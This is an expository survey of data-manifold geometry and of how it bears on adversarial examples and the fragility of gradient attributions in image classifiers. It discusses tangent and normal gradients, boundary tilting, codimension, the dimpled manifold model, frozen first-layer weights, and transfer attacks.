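# Data-manifold geometry and the robustness of gradients and attributions

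## Manifolds, gradients and attributions: the concepts needed

Machine learning researchers assume that real data, such as photographs, lie on or near a low-dimensional surface within the far larger space of all possible inputs. This surface is called the data manifold. Researchers have used it to explain two weaknesses of neural networks that classify images. A change to an image too small for a person to notice can flip the network's prediction. A change that small can also scramble the attribution, a set of scores for how much each pixel contributed to the output. Some researchers trace both weaknesses to directions that lead off the data manifold. Others point to how sharply the network's function bends, and a third group denies that the manifold is the cause. All these explanations use the same few geometric concepts, most of which can be illustrated with a line drawn on a plane.

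### The data manifold

The ISOMAP faces are a standard test set of 698 grayscale pictures of one sculpted head. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels, so it is a list of 4,096 brightness values, or a single point in a space with 4,096 axes. But only three numbers are thought to vary from picture to picture, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting. Changing one of the camera numbers slightly changes thousands of pixel values together. The pictures therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional sheet inside the 4,096-dimensional space. The number of input coordinates is the ambient dimension D (here 4,096), the number of dimensions of the sheet is the intrinsic dimension d (here 3), and the difference D − d is the codimension (here 4,093).

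The figure of three comes from knowing how the pictures were made, and it is harder to recover from the pixels alone. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) lists results from eight estimators on these faces, ranging from 3.49 to 25.71. All eight got worse on synthetic surfaces with added noise, and more data did not help.

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data in general have this structure. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), by Pope and colleagues, gives two reasons to believe it for images. Small transformations, such as a change of contrast or brightness, turn any image into a close neighbour, and pixels drawn at random hardly ever make a meaningful picture. The paper also calls the hypothesis controversial. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density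 estimation* (2024) reports that Pope and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, between 25 and 40.

A single connected surface is probably too simple a model of the data. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) presents evidence that images of different classes lie on disconnected pieces, and that in most of the common data sets these pieces differ in intrinsic dimension. This has little effect on what follows, because the definitions apply at one data point at a time.

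### Splitting the gradient

Near any data point x the manifold looks almost flat, and the flat space that touches it there is the tangent space. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe it as all directions v such that x + v stays close to the manifold when v is short. For the faces, the tangent directions are the pixel changes that come from moving the camera or the lamp slightly. The D − d directions perpendicular to them are the normal directions. Faint random noise added to the picture lies almost entirely in the normal directions, since a random direction is very unlikely to match a change of camera or light. A perturbation along tangent directions is called on-manifold, and one along normal directions is called off-manifold.

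Now let f(x) be the network's score for the class it predicts. The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of f with respect to each of the D coordinates. Let P be the projection onto the tangent space, the matrix that keeps the tangent part of a vector and discards the rest. If $q_1, \dots, q_d$ are perpendicular tangent directions of length one, then $P = \sum_i q_i q_i^\top$. With I for the identity matrix, the gradient splits into two parts:

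$$\nabla f = P\nabla f + (I-P)\nabla f$$

The first part is tangent and the second normal. They are perpendicular, because P is symmetric and projecting twice does the same as projecting once ($P^2 = P$), so their inner product is $\nabla f^\top (P - P^2)\nabla f = 0$. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \|P\nabla f\|^2 + \|(I-P)\nabla f\|^2$$

For example, suppose that inputs have two coordinates and all data lie on the line through the origin in the direction q = (0.8, 0.6). The normal direction is n = (−0.6, 0.8). Let the model be f(x) = −2x₁ + 11x₂, whose gradient is (−2, 11) everywhere. The component of the gradient along q is −2 × 0.8 + 11 × 0.6 = 5, so P∇f = 5q = (4, 3). The rest of the gradient is (−6, 8) = 10n. The squared lengths of these two parts are 25 and 100, which add up to the squared length of the gradient, (−2)² + 11² = 125.

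At the data point (0.8, 0.6), f is 5. A step of length 0.1 along the line leads to (0.88, 0.66) and raises f to 5.5. A step of the same length perpendicular to the line leads to (0.74, 0.68) and raises f to 6. So this model is twice as sensitive to a step off the line, where there are no data, as to a step along it.

Manifold alignment is the degree to which the gradient lies in the tangent directions. Bordt and colleagues measure it for any attribution E by the ratio ‖PE‖/‖E‖, which is 1 for a vector entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one normal to it. In the example it is 5/√125, or about 0.45. This ratio compares lengths, and the tangent share of the squared length is only 0.2. The ratio should be compared with that of a random vector, which also has some tangent part and an expected ratio of about √(d/D). In the plane this baseline is roughly 0.7, so 0.45 is worse than chance. On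 the handwritten-digit data set that Bordt and colleagues call MNIST32, with d = 10 and D = 1,024, the baseline is about 0.1, so a ratio of 0.45 would be more than four times chance.

### Estimating the tangent space

Nobody knows the true tangent space of real photographs, so experimenters estimate it, often with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short code z and a decoder G that turns the code back into an image. As z varies, G(z) traces out a surface, which experimenters use as an approximation of the data manifold.

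The derivatives of the decoder form a matrix, the Jacobian ∂G/∂z. Its j-th column shows how every pixel of the decoded image changes as the j-th number in the code changes, so each column is a tangent direction of the decoder's surface. The columns are usually not perpendicular, and some code numbers barely affect the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) therefore applies a singular value decomposition, following *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017). This gives perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in image space, ranked by how much the image changes along them when the code changes. The paper keeps the first d vectors and sets $P = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top$.

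Their proof that this gives the true tangent space covers only an ideal autoencoder, one that reconstructs every data point perfectly and decodes every code to a point on the manifold. They expect a good approximation from a well-trained real autoencoder, but errors in it become a serious problem when one asks whether attacks leave the manifold.

Fitting a plane through a data point's nearest neighbours in the training set takes less computation. Anders and colleagues did this with 30-dimensional planes for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for a similar set of clothing pictures. The method failed on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, where a picture's nearest neighbour is typically a quite different picture. The autoencoder method they used there took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

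Bordt and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by generating the data. They train a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also decode randomly drawn codes, and use its decoded images as a new data set, such as MNIST32. Every image then lies exactly on the decoder's surface, and the decoder's derivatives give the tangent directions. The drawbacks are that the images are synthetic and the codes must be short, because with d close to D every vector would count as tangent. Generators good enough for realistic photographs tend to need long codes, so for CIFAR10 Bordt and colleagues instead pass the real images through an autoencoder with a code of 144 numbers and treat the reconstructions as the data.

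### Attributions

The attribution methods relevant here all start from f, which is by convention the score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

- The gradient, ∇f(x), gives each pixel a score for how much a tiny change in it would change the output.
- Gradient times input is x ⊙ ∇f(x). For a linear model it gives the exact contribution of each coordinate.
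- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, to x: $(x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x}))\,dt$. Nothing guarantees that the points on this path lie on the data manifold.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over N noisy copies of the input, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f(x-\epsilon_i)$, with N typically between 10 and 50. With many copies this approaches the gradient of a blurred version of f.
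- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output neuron and passes its relevance back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In a common version only positive weights count.

Relevance propagation can be similar to the other methods, although it looks different. Anders and colleagues point out that one standard form of it gives the same result as gradient times input in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero.

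### What an adversary may change

The first attacks targeted the network's prediction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) demonstrated them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network label x + r as l, with all pixel values kept between 0 and 1. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image. In the examples they show for AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

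Such perturbations have little in common with random noise. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified 51% of digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it classified none of the far fainter adversarial versions correctly. Many adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so the fault was not specific to one training run. Prediction robustness means how little the output changes under a small, adversarially chosen change to the input.

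An adversary can also change the attribution without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) introduced this attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They looked for the perturbation that changes the attribution most while keeping the predicted label the same and limiting the change in each pixel. They tested the attack on the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a propagation method, using 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one case, the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck" after the attribution had moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

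Some of this instability occurs without an adversary. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The designed attacks changed the attributions far more. They explain that the gradient correctly describes the network at both inputs, and that the instability comes from the network behaving so differently at two nearly identical points.

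Keeping the predicted label the same is a fairly loose condition, since the class scores can still change. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tightened it by penalising any change in the network's whole output, and they could still make a picture of a dog yield the attribution map of a cat. Attribution robustness means how little the attribution changes under a small, adversarially chosen change to the input that leaves the whole output about the same.

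The third possible target is the model itself. The adversary leaves the inputs unchanged and retrains the network so that its predictions on the data stay nearly the same but its attributions change. Anders and colleagues study this case and credit Heo and colleagues (2019) with proposing it. A model's resistance to the first two attacks does not show that it would resist this one, because the attacker is the person who ships the model.

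### Training and smoothing for robustness

Adversarial training perturbs each training input, within a small radius, to raise the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as much as possible, then adjusts the network to lower the loss on the perturbed input. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into their MNIST training when *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster way to generate them.

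Gradient-norm regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. To a first approximation, a perturbation of length ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the gradient's length, so small perturbations can raise the loss less when the gradient is shorter.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. A small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so one can prove that the returned label cannot change within a certain radius of the input. This radius depends on the noise level and on how far the most common label leads the others.

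### Two kinds of curvature

"Curvature" has two meanings in this literature, which apply to different objects. The first, manifold curvature, is how fast the data manifold bends. *On Explicit Curvature Regularization in Deep Generative Models* (2023) describes a manifold as curved at x if the tangent space changes as one moves from x to a neighbouring point. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R everywhere, so a small sphere bends more than a large one. Image data may bend only mildly. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* found "surprisingly little curvature" in the surfaces that variational autoencoders learned from photographs of faces and of house numbers, though it tested only that type of network and those two data sets.

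Function curvature is how fast the model's input gradient changes. The relevant object is the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of f. For a small perturbation δ, as Ghorbani and colleagues write,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has H = 0 and the same gradient everywhere, so no perturbation can change its gradient attribution. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same property through the level set, the set of inputs that give the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to the level set, so it changes direction quickly where the level set bends sharply. They use this relationship to derive a limit on how much an attribution can change.

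The function and the manifold can each be curved without the other. For example, the linear model from before has no curvature, and its gradient is (−2, 11) everywhere. If the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin instead of on a line, the tangent direction at (1, 0) is vertical and the tangent part of the gradient is (0, 11). At (0, 1) the tangent direction is horizontal and the tangent part is (−2, 0). The gradient's alignment with the manifold changes from nearly perfect to poor only because the tangent direction changes.

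For the opposite case, let the data fill the plane x₃ = 0 in three dimensions, and let f(x) = 100x₁x₂. The manifold has no curvature, and the gradient (100x₂, 100x₁, 0) is tangent to it at every point. At (0.1, 0, 0) the gradient is (0, 10, 0), which gives all the credit to the second coordinate. At (0, 0.1, 0), about 0.14 away, the output is the same, but the gradient is (10, 0, 0) and gives all the credit to the first.

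## The view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training points. If those points lie on a low-dimensional manifold, the outputs off the manifold can take almost any value without changing the loss, and nearly all directions lead off it. In the linear model from the previous section, the data lie on the line through the origin in the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient is (−2, 11). The model 4x₁ + 3x₂ matches this model's output everywhere on that line. Suppose both models classify points by the sign of the output, so that the decision boundary is where the output is zero. At (0.8, 0.6) both outputs are 5, but the boundary is 5/√125 ≈ 0.45 away for the original model and 1 away for the other. Adding 100 times the normal direction (−0.6, 0.8) to the gradient (4, 3) brings the boundary to within 0.05 of that point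 without changing the label of any data point.

So a classifier can classify all the data correctly and still misclassify points right next to them. This alone doesn't explain adversarial examples, because training might still favour models whose decision boundaries are far from the data. The case for the off-manifold view therefore depends on explaining why training would produce a boundary close to the data.

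### Tilted boundaries

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that, in a linear classifier, many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output when an image has many pixels. They argue that the output itself grows at the same rate, so the relative change stays constant. To check this, they enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap it can, on each version. Both machines had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations that fooled them were equally visible.

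In their own explanation, the boundary separates the classes well where there are data, but it extends beyond the data and can tilt until it lies close to the data. They measure the tilt by the deviation angle, the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class means. A boundary that passes through the midpoint between the means lies a·cos(angle) from each mean, where a is half the distance between them. This distance shrinks to zero as the angle approaches 90°.

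Leaning costs almost no accuracy if the boundary leans along a direction in which the data barely vary. Let the data be normally distributed, with variance v along one direction and a much smaller variance v_z along another, and let θ be the angle of the weight vector away from the high-variance direction. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the label of this share of the data:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{v_z/v}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{v_z/v}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

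With v = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, and with v_z = 0 it changes none. If the class means differ only along the high-variance direction, the same tilt reduces their distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, since a low-variance direction can help separate a few awkward training images. They trained support vector machines on the threes and sevens with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that discourages a close fit to individual images. The deviation angle rose from about 4° under the strongest penalty to about 83° under the weakest, and test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. With weak penalties, the weight vector looked like random noise and lay mostly along low-variance directions. The adversarial perturbations became faint and looked meaningless,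 like those that fool deep networks.

Their most extreme case involved whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every principal direction. Numerical error had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening amplified it. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ in pixel space could flip its label.

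All of this concerns linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that it extends to deep networks, based on how similar the perturbations look. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) goes further and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. However, if the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, overfitting gives no reason for the boundary to lean in the normal directions. The data have no variance in those directions, so leaning that way can't help separate the classes, which is why the support vector machines never tilted along exactly flat directions.

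### Counting the directions that lead away

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain adversarial examples mainly by codimension. They argue that a network learns a boundary that classifies the points on the manifold correctly but many points near it incorrectly, and that a higher codimension gives more directions in which to find a misclassified point. They contrast this with explanations based only on the number of input coordinates, such as *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). A standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so an intrinsic dimension of 25 to 40 leaves a codimension above 150,000.

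High codimension also makes adversarial training look less thorough than it sounds. Ideally, the balls within which it perturbs the training points would fill the whole neighbourhood of the manifold. Take a flat d-dimensional piece of manifold with volume V and N training points on it. Its neighbourhood consists of all points reached by moving up to ε from the manifold in a normal direction. Write vₙ for the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Dividing the total volume of N balls of radius ε by the volume of the neighbourhood gives

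$$\text{share covered} \le \frac{N\,v_D\,\varepsilon^{D}}{V\,v_{D-d}\,\varepsilon^{D-d}} = \frac{N\varepsilon^d}{V}\cdot\frac{v_D}{v_{D-d}}$$

For a two-dimensional manifold the last factor is 2π/D. If 100 training points lie on a regular grid in a unit square and ε is 0.1, every point of the square is within 0.071 of a training point, so the balls cover the square completely. But they cover at most 6.3% of its neighbourhood when D is 100, and at most 0.63% when D is 1,000. The uncovered inputs are both off the manifold and some distance along it from the nearest training point.

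The follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), analyses adversarial training within this framework and proposes constraining perturbations to Voronoi cells instead of balls. A training point's Voronoi cell is the set of inputs closer to it than to any other training point, so the cells leave no gaps. The paper reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST for its time and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

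The volume calculation limits what adversarial training can guarantee, but a network that is right inside the balls may well be right between them too. High codimension alone also does not make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits have over 39,000 extra coordinates but hardly any new variation apart from faint noise, and the support vector machine became no easier to fool. Extra directions matter only if the classifier is sensitive to them. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell themselves found that sensitivity to codimension differs between classification algorithms.

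### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that neural networks acquire this sensitivity because it makes the training data easier to fit. They trained a network on clusters of red and blue points arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The network's decision boundary lay almost flat along the whole sheet, dipping just below the red points and rising just above the blue ones. It did not separate the colours with vertical walls through the sheet, as one might expect.

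They divide training into two phases:

- In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the manifold. Where it starts out above the sheet, only one colour is on the wrong side, and correcting those points pushes the boundary down. Where it starts out below, correcting the other colour pushes it up. Either way it ends up near the sheet.
- In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, the boundary bends around the individual clusters to get their labels right.

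A steep output in the direction normal to the manifold makes the second phase easier, because the boundary has to bend less to give a point a confident label. But the steepness also means that a tiny step off the manifold changes the label, so adversarial examples lie close to the data.

The model explains several odd facts. Adversarial perturbations look like noise and nothing like the target class because they are roughly perpendicular to the direction in which images of that class lie. Robust networks tend to be less accurate because a limit on steepness forces the boundary to bend more sharply, which may make it miss small clusters. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training mainly to deepen the dimples, so that the shortest path across the boundary would run more along the manifold.

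They also apply the model to a surprising experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019). In a two-class version, one trains a network on pictures of cats and guacamole, uses it to turn every picture into an adversarial example of the other class, and trains a second network only on these altered pictures, with the cats labelled as guacamole and the guacamole labelled as cats. The second network still classifies many ordinary pictures correctly. On the dimpled account, the first network's boundary passes a distance h below each cat. The adversarial cat sits 2h below the original, on the far side of the boundary, and is labelled "guacamole". To fit this label, the second network needs a boundary above the adversarial cat. If its dimples are also h deep, that boundary lies h below the original cat, where the first network's boundary was. The explanation is neat, but Shamir and colleagues worked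 it out after the result was known, and it depends on both networks having dimples of about the same depth.

Nobody can see the boundary for real images, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from the CIFAR10 test images during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated without falling further, which is consistent with the two phases. But the distance was already small before training started, and a falling distance doesn't show that the boundary has taken on the shape of the manifold.

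They then attacked trained networks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the total change within a set radius. They estimated the tangent space from an autoencoder and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its tangent part, so a high ratio means the perturbation is mostly normal to the manifold. They also ran attacks restricted to tangent directions and attacks restricted to normal directions. The last two columns of the table give the distance these attacks needed, as a multiple of the distance for an unrestricted attack.

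| Data set | Pixel values (D) | Tangent directions (d) | Ratio for a random vector | Ratio for attacks | Distance, tangent only | Distance, normal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

Adversarial perturbations restricted to the normal directions are barely longer than unrestricted ones, while those restricted to the tangent directions are several times longer. The tangent part of an unrestricted perturbation contributed only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the class scores on the three data sets.

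These figures are weaker support for the dimpled manifold than they seem. If the network is roughly linear over such short distances, the tangent-only distance should be close to the ratio for attacks, because both measure how much of the gradient is tangent. The two columns do roughly agree, so they amount to one piece of evidence. A gradient in a random direction would give about 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5. Only the CIFAR10 network is more sensitive to normal directions than this baseline, and the MNIST network is clearly less sensitive. The attacks are mostly off-manifold because most directions are, which is the codimension argument, so the figures don't show that training makes networks especially steep in the normal directions.

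The estimate of the tangent space is also unreliable, because it is taken at the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image rather than at the image itself. On CIFAR10, Shamir and colleagues report that the reconstruction is on average 7.88 away from the original, while the adversarial examples are only about 0.3 away.

### Weights that training never touches

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that normal sensitivity can have a much simpler source. In their setting, networks are steep in the normal directions because they start out that way and training doesn't change that.

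They assume that the data lie in a d-dimensional linear subspace, meaning a flat manifold through the origin. Write ℓ = D − d for the codimension. The network has m hidden neurons:

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$$

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Each output weight uᵢ is randomly set to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. Gradient descent trains the first-layer weight vectors wᵢ, whose coordinates start as normally distributed random numbers with variance 1/D, a standard choice.

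Let the training points be xⱼ with labels yⱼ = ±1, and let the loss at each point be L(yⱼN(xⱼ)), where L(q) = log(1 + e^(−q)). By the chain rule, the derivative of the total loss with respect to wᵢ is

$$\sum_j L'\big(y_jN(x_j)\big)\;y_j\,u_i\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x_j)\;x_j$$

Everything in front of the final xⱼ is a plain number. Each update to wᵢ is therefore a weighted sum of training points. Let P again be the projection onto the tangent space, which here is the data subspace itself. All training points lie in it, so (I − P)xⱼ = 0, and the normal part of every update is zero:

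$$(I-P)\,w_i^{\text{after training}}=(I-P)\,w_i^{\text{at the start}}$$

This holds for any labels, step size and number of steps. After training, the normal part of each weight vector is still the random noise it started with.

This noise appears in the input gradient. At a data point x, the gradient of N is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the active neurons, those with a positive input. Its normal part is the sum of uᵢ(I − P)wᵢ over the same neurons. Since x has no normal part, the noise has no influence on which neurons are active, and the terms add up like independent random vectors. With k active neurons, the expected squared length of the sum is kℓ/(mD). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

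$$\|(I-P)\nabla N(x)\|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,D}}$$

For example, suppose the data fill a 32-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, and half the neurons are active. The part of the gradient normal to this subspace then has a typical length of about 0.69, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.49.

A large gradient at one point doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, since the gradient could change a short distance away. A second theorem closes this gap. Let k′ be the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the prediction at x. If ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²D), then with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + D^(−1/2)) there is a perturbation z in the normal directions that flips the label and satisfies

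$$\|z\|\;\le\;8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{D}{\ell}}$$

To construct z for a positive prediction, Melamed and colleagues add up the normal parts of all weight vectors with negative output weights and subtract those with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a step along this sum raises the input of every neuron that lowers the output and reduces the input of every neuron that raises it. For a negative prediction, a step in the opposite direction works. The same vector therefore changes the network's prediction at every point of the subspace, and only its sign and the length of the step depend on the image.

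The theorem is more limited in practice than this sounds. Its condition on ℓ, which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof, allows at most three hidden neurons for images the size of MNIST digits and about 200 for standard ImageNet photographs. If a quarter of all neurons count towards k′ and nearly all directions are normal, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 45 times the network's output. An ImageNet-sized input with coordinates of around 1 has length 388, so with an output of 1 the perturbation is at most 12% of the input's length. An MNIST-sized input has length 28, so the bound is larger than the input itself and isn't useful. The result is most informative for very large inputs, because the length of the input grows as √D and the bound grows much more slowly.

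### Removing the leftover noise

If leftover noise is the cause, there are two obvious cures: start with less of it, or let it decay during training.

Melamed and colleagues show that when the weights start with standard deviation β instead of 1/√D, the normal gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), again with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). Choosing β = 1/(D√2) brings this bound below 1/√D. Judging by the gradient, flipping the label of an input with length around √D and output around 1 would then take a perturbation about as long as the input.

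Weight decay adds the penalty ½λ‖w‖² to the loss, so each step of size η also subtracts ηλwᵢ from the weights. In the tangent directions the data push back. In the normal directions the penalty is the only thing acting, and after T steps

$$(I-P)\,w_i^{(T)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\,(I-P)\,w_i^{(0)}$$

With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, each step multiplies the noise by 0.9999. After 10,000 steps, 37% of the noise is left, and the normal gradient in the example above has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.25. After 36,800 steps, 2.5% of the noise is left and the gradient is about 0.017.

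Common weight decay settings can be far too weak to remove this noise. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier with a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0001, for 40 epochs in batches of 200. On the full training set of 60,000 digits, that is 12,000 steps. Each step multiplies the noise by 0.999999, so almost 99% of it would survive. This may be why weight decay, which is routine in deep learning, hasn't eliminated adversarial examples.

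Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies. When they trained an ordinary two-layer network on seven points on a line in the plane, its decision boundary lay close to the line. Dividing the initial weights by 3, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary much further away in the normal direction. A five-layer network with all layers trained behaved the same way. They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions and attacked 200 random points. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks in the normal directions, but made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace.

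That last experiment is probably the best evidence in this section, because it changes the supposed cause while keeping the data and architecture fixed. But the projection forced the digits into an exact subspace. With real digits, it takes 153 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% is spread over the other dimensions.

### How far the frozen weights extend

In any network with a fully connected first layer, the loss gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, however many layers follow. Gradient descent therefore leaves the component of these weights normal to the data subspace at its initial value in deep networks too, and only the theorems' bounds on gradients and perturbations require two layers. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the update separately, can change the normal component. In convolutional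 networks, which apply the same small filter across the image, the updates are sums of image patches, and these may span every direction in the filter's space, so that no component stays fixed.

The assumption that the manifold is flat is a more serious restriction. The weights stay frozen only in directions perpendicular to every training point. On a curved manifold, a normal direction at one point can be a tangent direction at another, and training points there will move the weights along it. For example, if the data lie on a circle around the origin, they span the whole plane and no direction is frozen. Tanay and Griffin's analysis of the threes and sevens gives a rough idea of what happens with real data. About 145 of the 784 directions were flat, far fewer than the codimension of any plausible digit manifold. Melamed and colleagues list general manifolds as an open problem.

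The theorem applies to a flat sheet only if the sheet passes through the origin. The sheet in Shamir and colleagues' cube lies at height 0.5, so every training point has a vertical coordinate of 0.5 and every update can change the vertical weights. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since training can build up normal sensitivity in the cube, as Shamir and colleagues claim in their dimpled manifold model, but can't in the setting of the theorem. The accounts still give different explanations for the sensitivity of real networks, and measuring the normal gradient before and after training would help to decide between them.

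### Transfer and manifold curvature

Shamir and colleagues said the main question their model leaves open is why an adversarial example for one network so often fools another. They hoped the answer lay in the shape of the image manifold, which is the same for all networks. Frozen random weights make this transfer harder to explain, if anything, because two networks with independent starting weights have unrelated noise in the normal directions.

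Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, turn the idea of a shared shape into a theory. They consider two-class models of the form f(x) = g(x)·φ(x), where

$$g(x)=\frac{\text{dist}(x,B)-\text{dist}(x,A)}{\text{dist}(x,B)+\text{dist}(x,A)},\qquad \varphi(x)=\frac{r-\text{dist}(x,M)}{r+\text{dist}(x,M)}$$

Here M is the data manifold, and A and B are the parts of it that the model has learned to assign to the two classes. The factor g is positive near A and negative near B. The factor φ is 1 on the manifold, falls to 0 at a distance r from it, and is negative beyond that. The model therefore gives sensible labels near the manifold and reversed labels further away.

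Suppose an attacker builds adversarial examples on one such model, the source, and uses them against another, the target. The models may have learned different sets A and B but share the same φ. Chen and Liu assume that the two classes are at least twice the attack radius apart. A perturbation within this radius from a point in the source's A or B is therefore too short to change the sign of g, so it can flip the source's label only by making φ negative. The target has the same φ, so its label flips too. All the source's adversarial examples at such points transfer, even where the source had the original label wrong. This matches an earlier finding by Papernot and colleagues that inaccurate source models can still produce attacks that work.

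Whether such examples exist depends on the shape of the manifold. Every compact smooth manifold has a distance Δ such that a step shorter than Δ in a normal direction never ends closer to another part of the manifold than to its starting point. Their Theorem 4.13 states that if r < Δ, every data point has an off-manifold adversarial example. The proof takes a step of length r₀ along a normal direction, with r₀ greater than r but smaller than both Δ and the attack radius. The new point is exactly r₀ from the manifold, where φ is negative. The proof also requires r to be smaller than the attack radius, a condition missing from the theorem's statement.

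Chen and Liu treat Δ as a measure of manifold curvature, though it is small either if the manifold bends sharply or if distant parts of it come close together. If a sheet is folded like an accordion with gaps of 0.2 between the folds, no point in a gap is more than 0.1 from the sheet. With r = 0.15, φ therefore stays positive in the gaps, and an attack into one fails. Chen and Liu suggest that regions like this are one reason transfer attacks succeed less often than other attacks.

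The condition r < Δ is sufficient but not necessary. If the folded sheet occupies only three dimensions of a larger space, a step perpendicular to all three leads away from every fold. When the codimension is in the thousands, such a direction may nearly always exist, and manifold curvature would then protect very few points.

The theory also assumes much of what we would like it to explain. Chen and Liu construct their classifiers by formula, and the φ they share already contains the weakness that makes the attacks transfer. Chen and Liu prove that ReLU networks can approximate these classifiers, but their bound on network size grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. The transfer result is also weaker for the approximations. It guarantees that an adversarial example reduces the target's confidence, but not that it changes the label. They trained one small network on two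 clusters of points in a plane within three-dimensional space, and its score fell with distance from the plane, as the theory requires. Neither the theorems nor this experiment shows whether two image classifiers trained separately have anything like the same φ.

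## The view that attributions are unreliable because the data leave normal gradients undetermined

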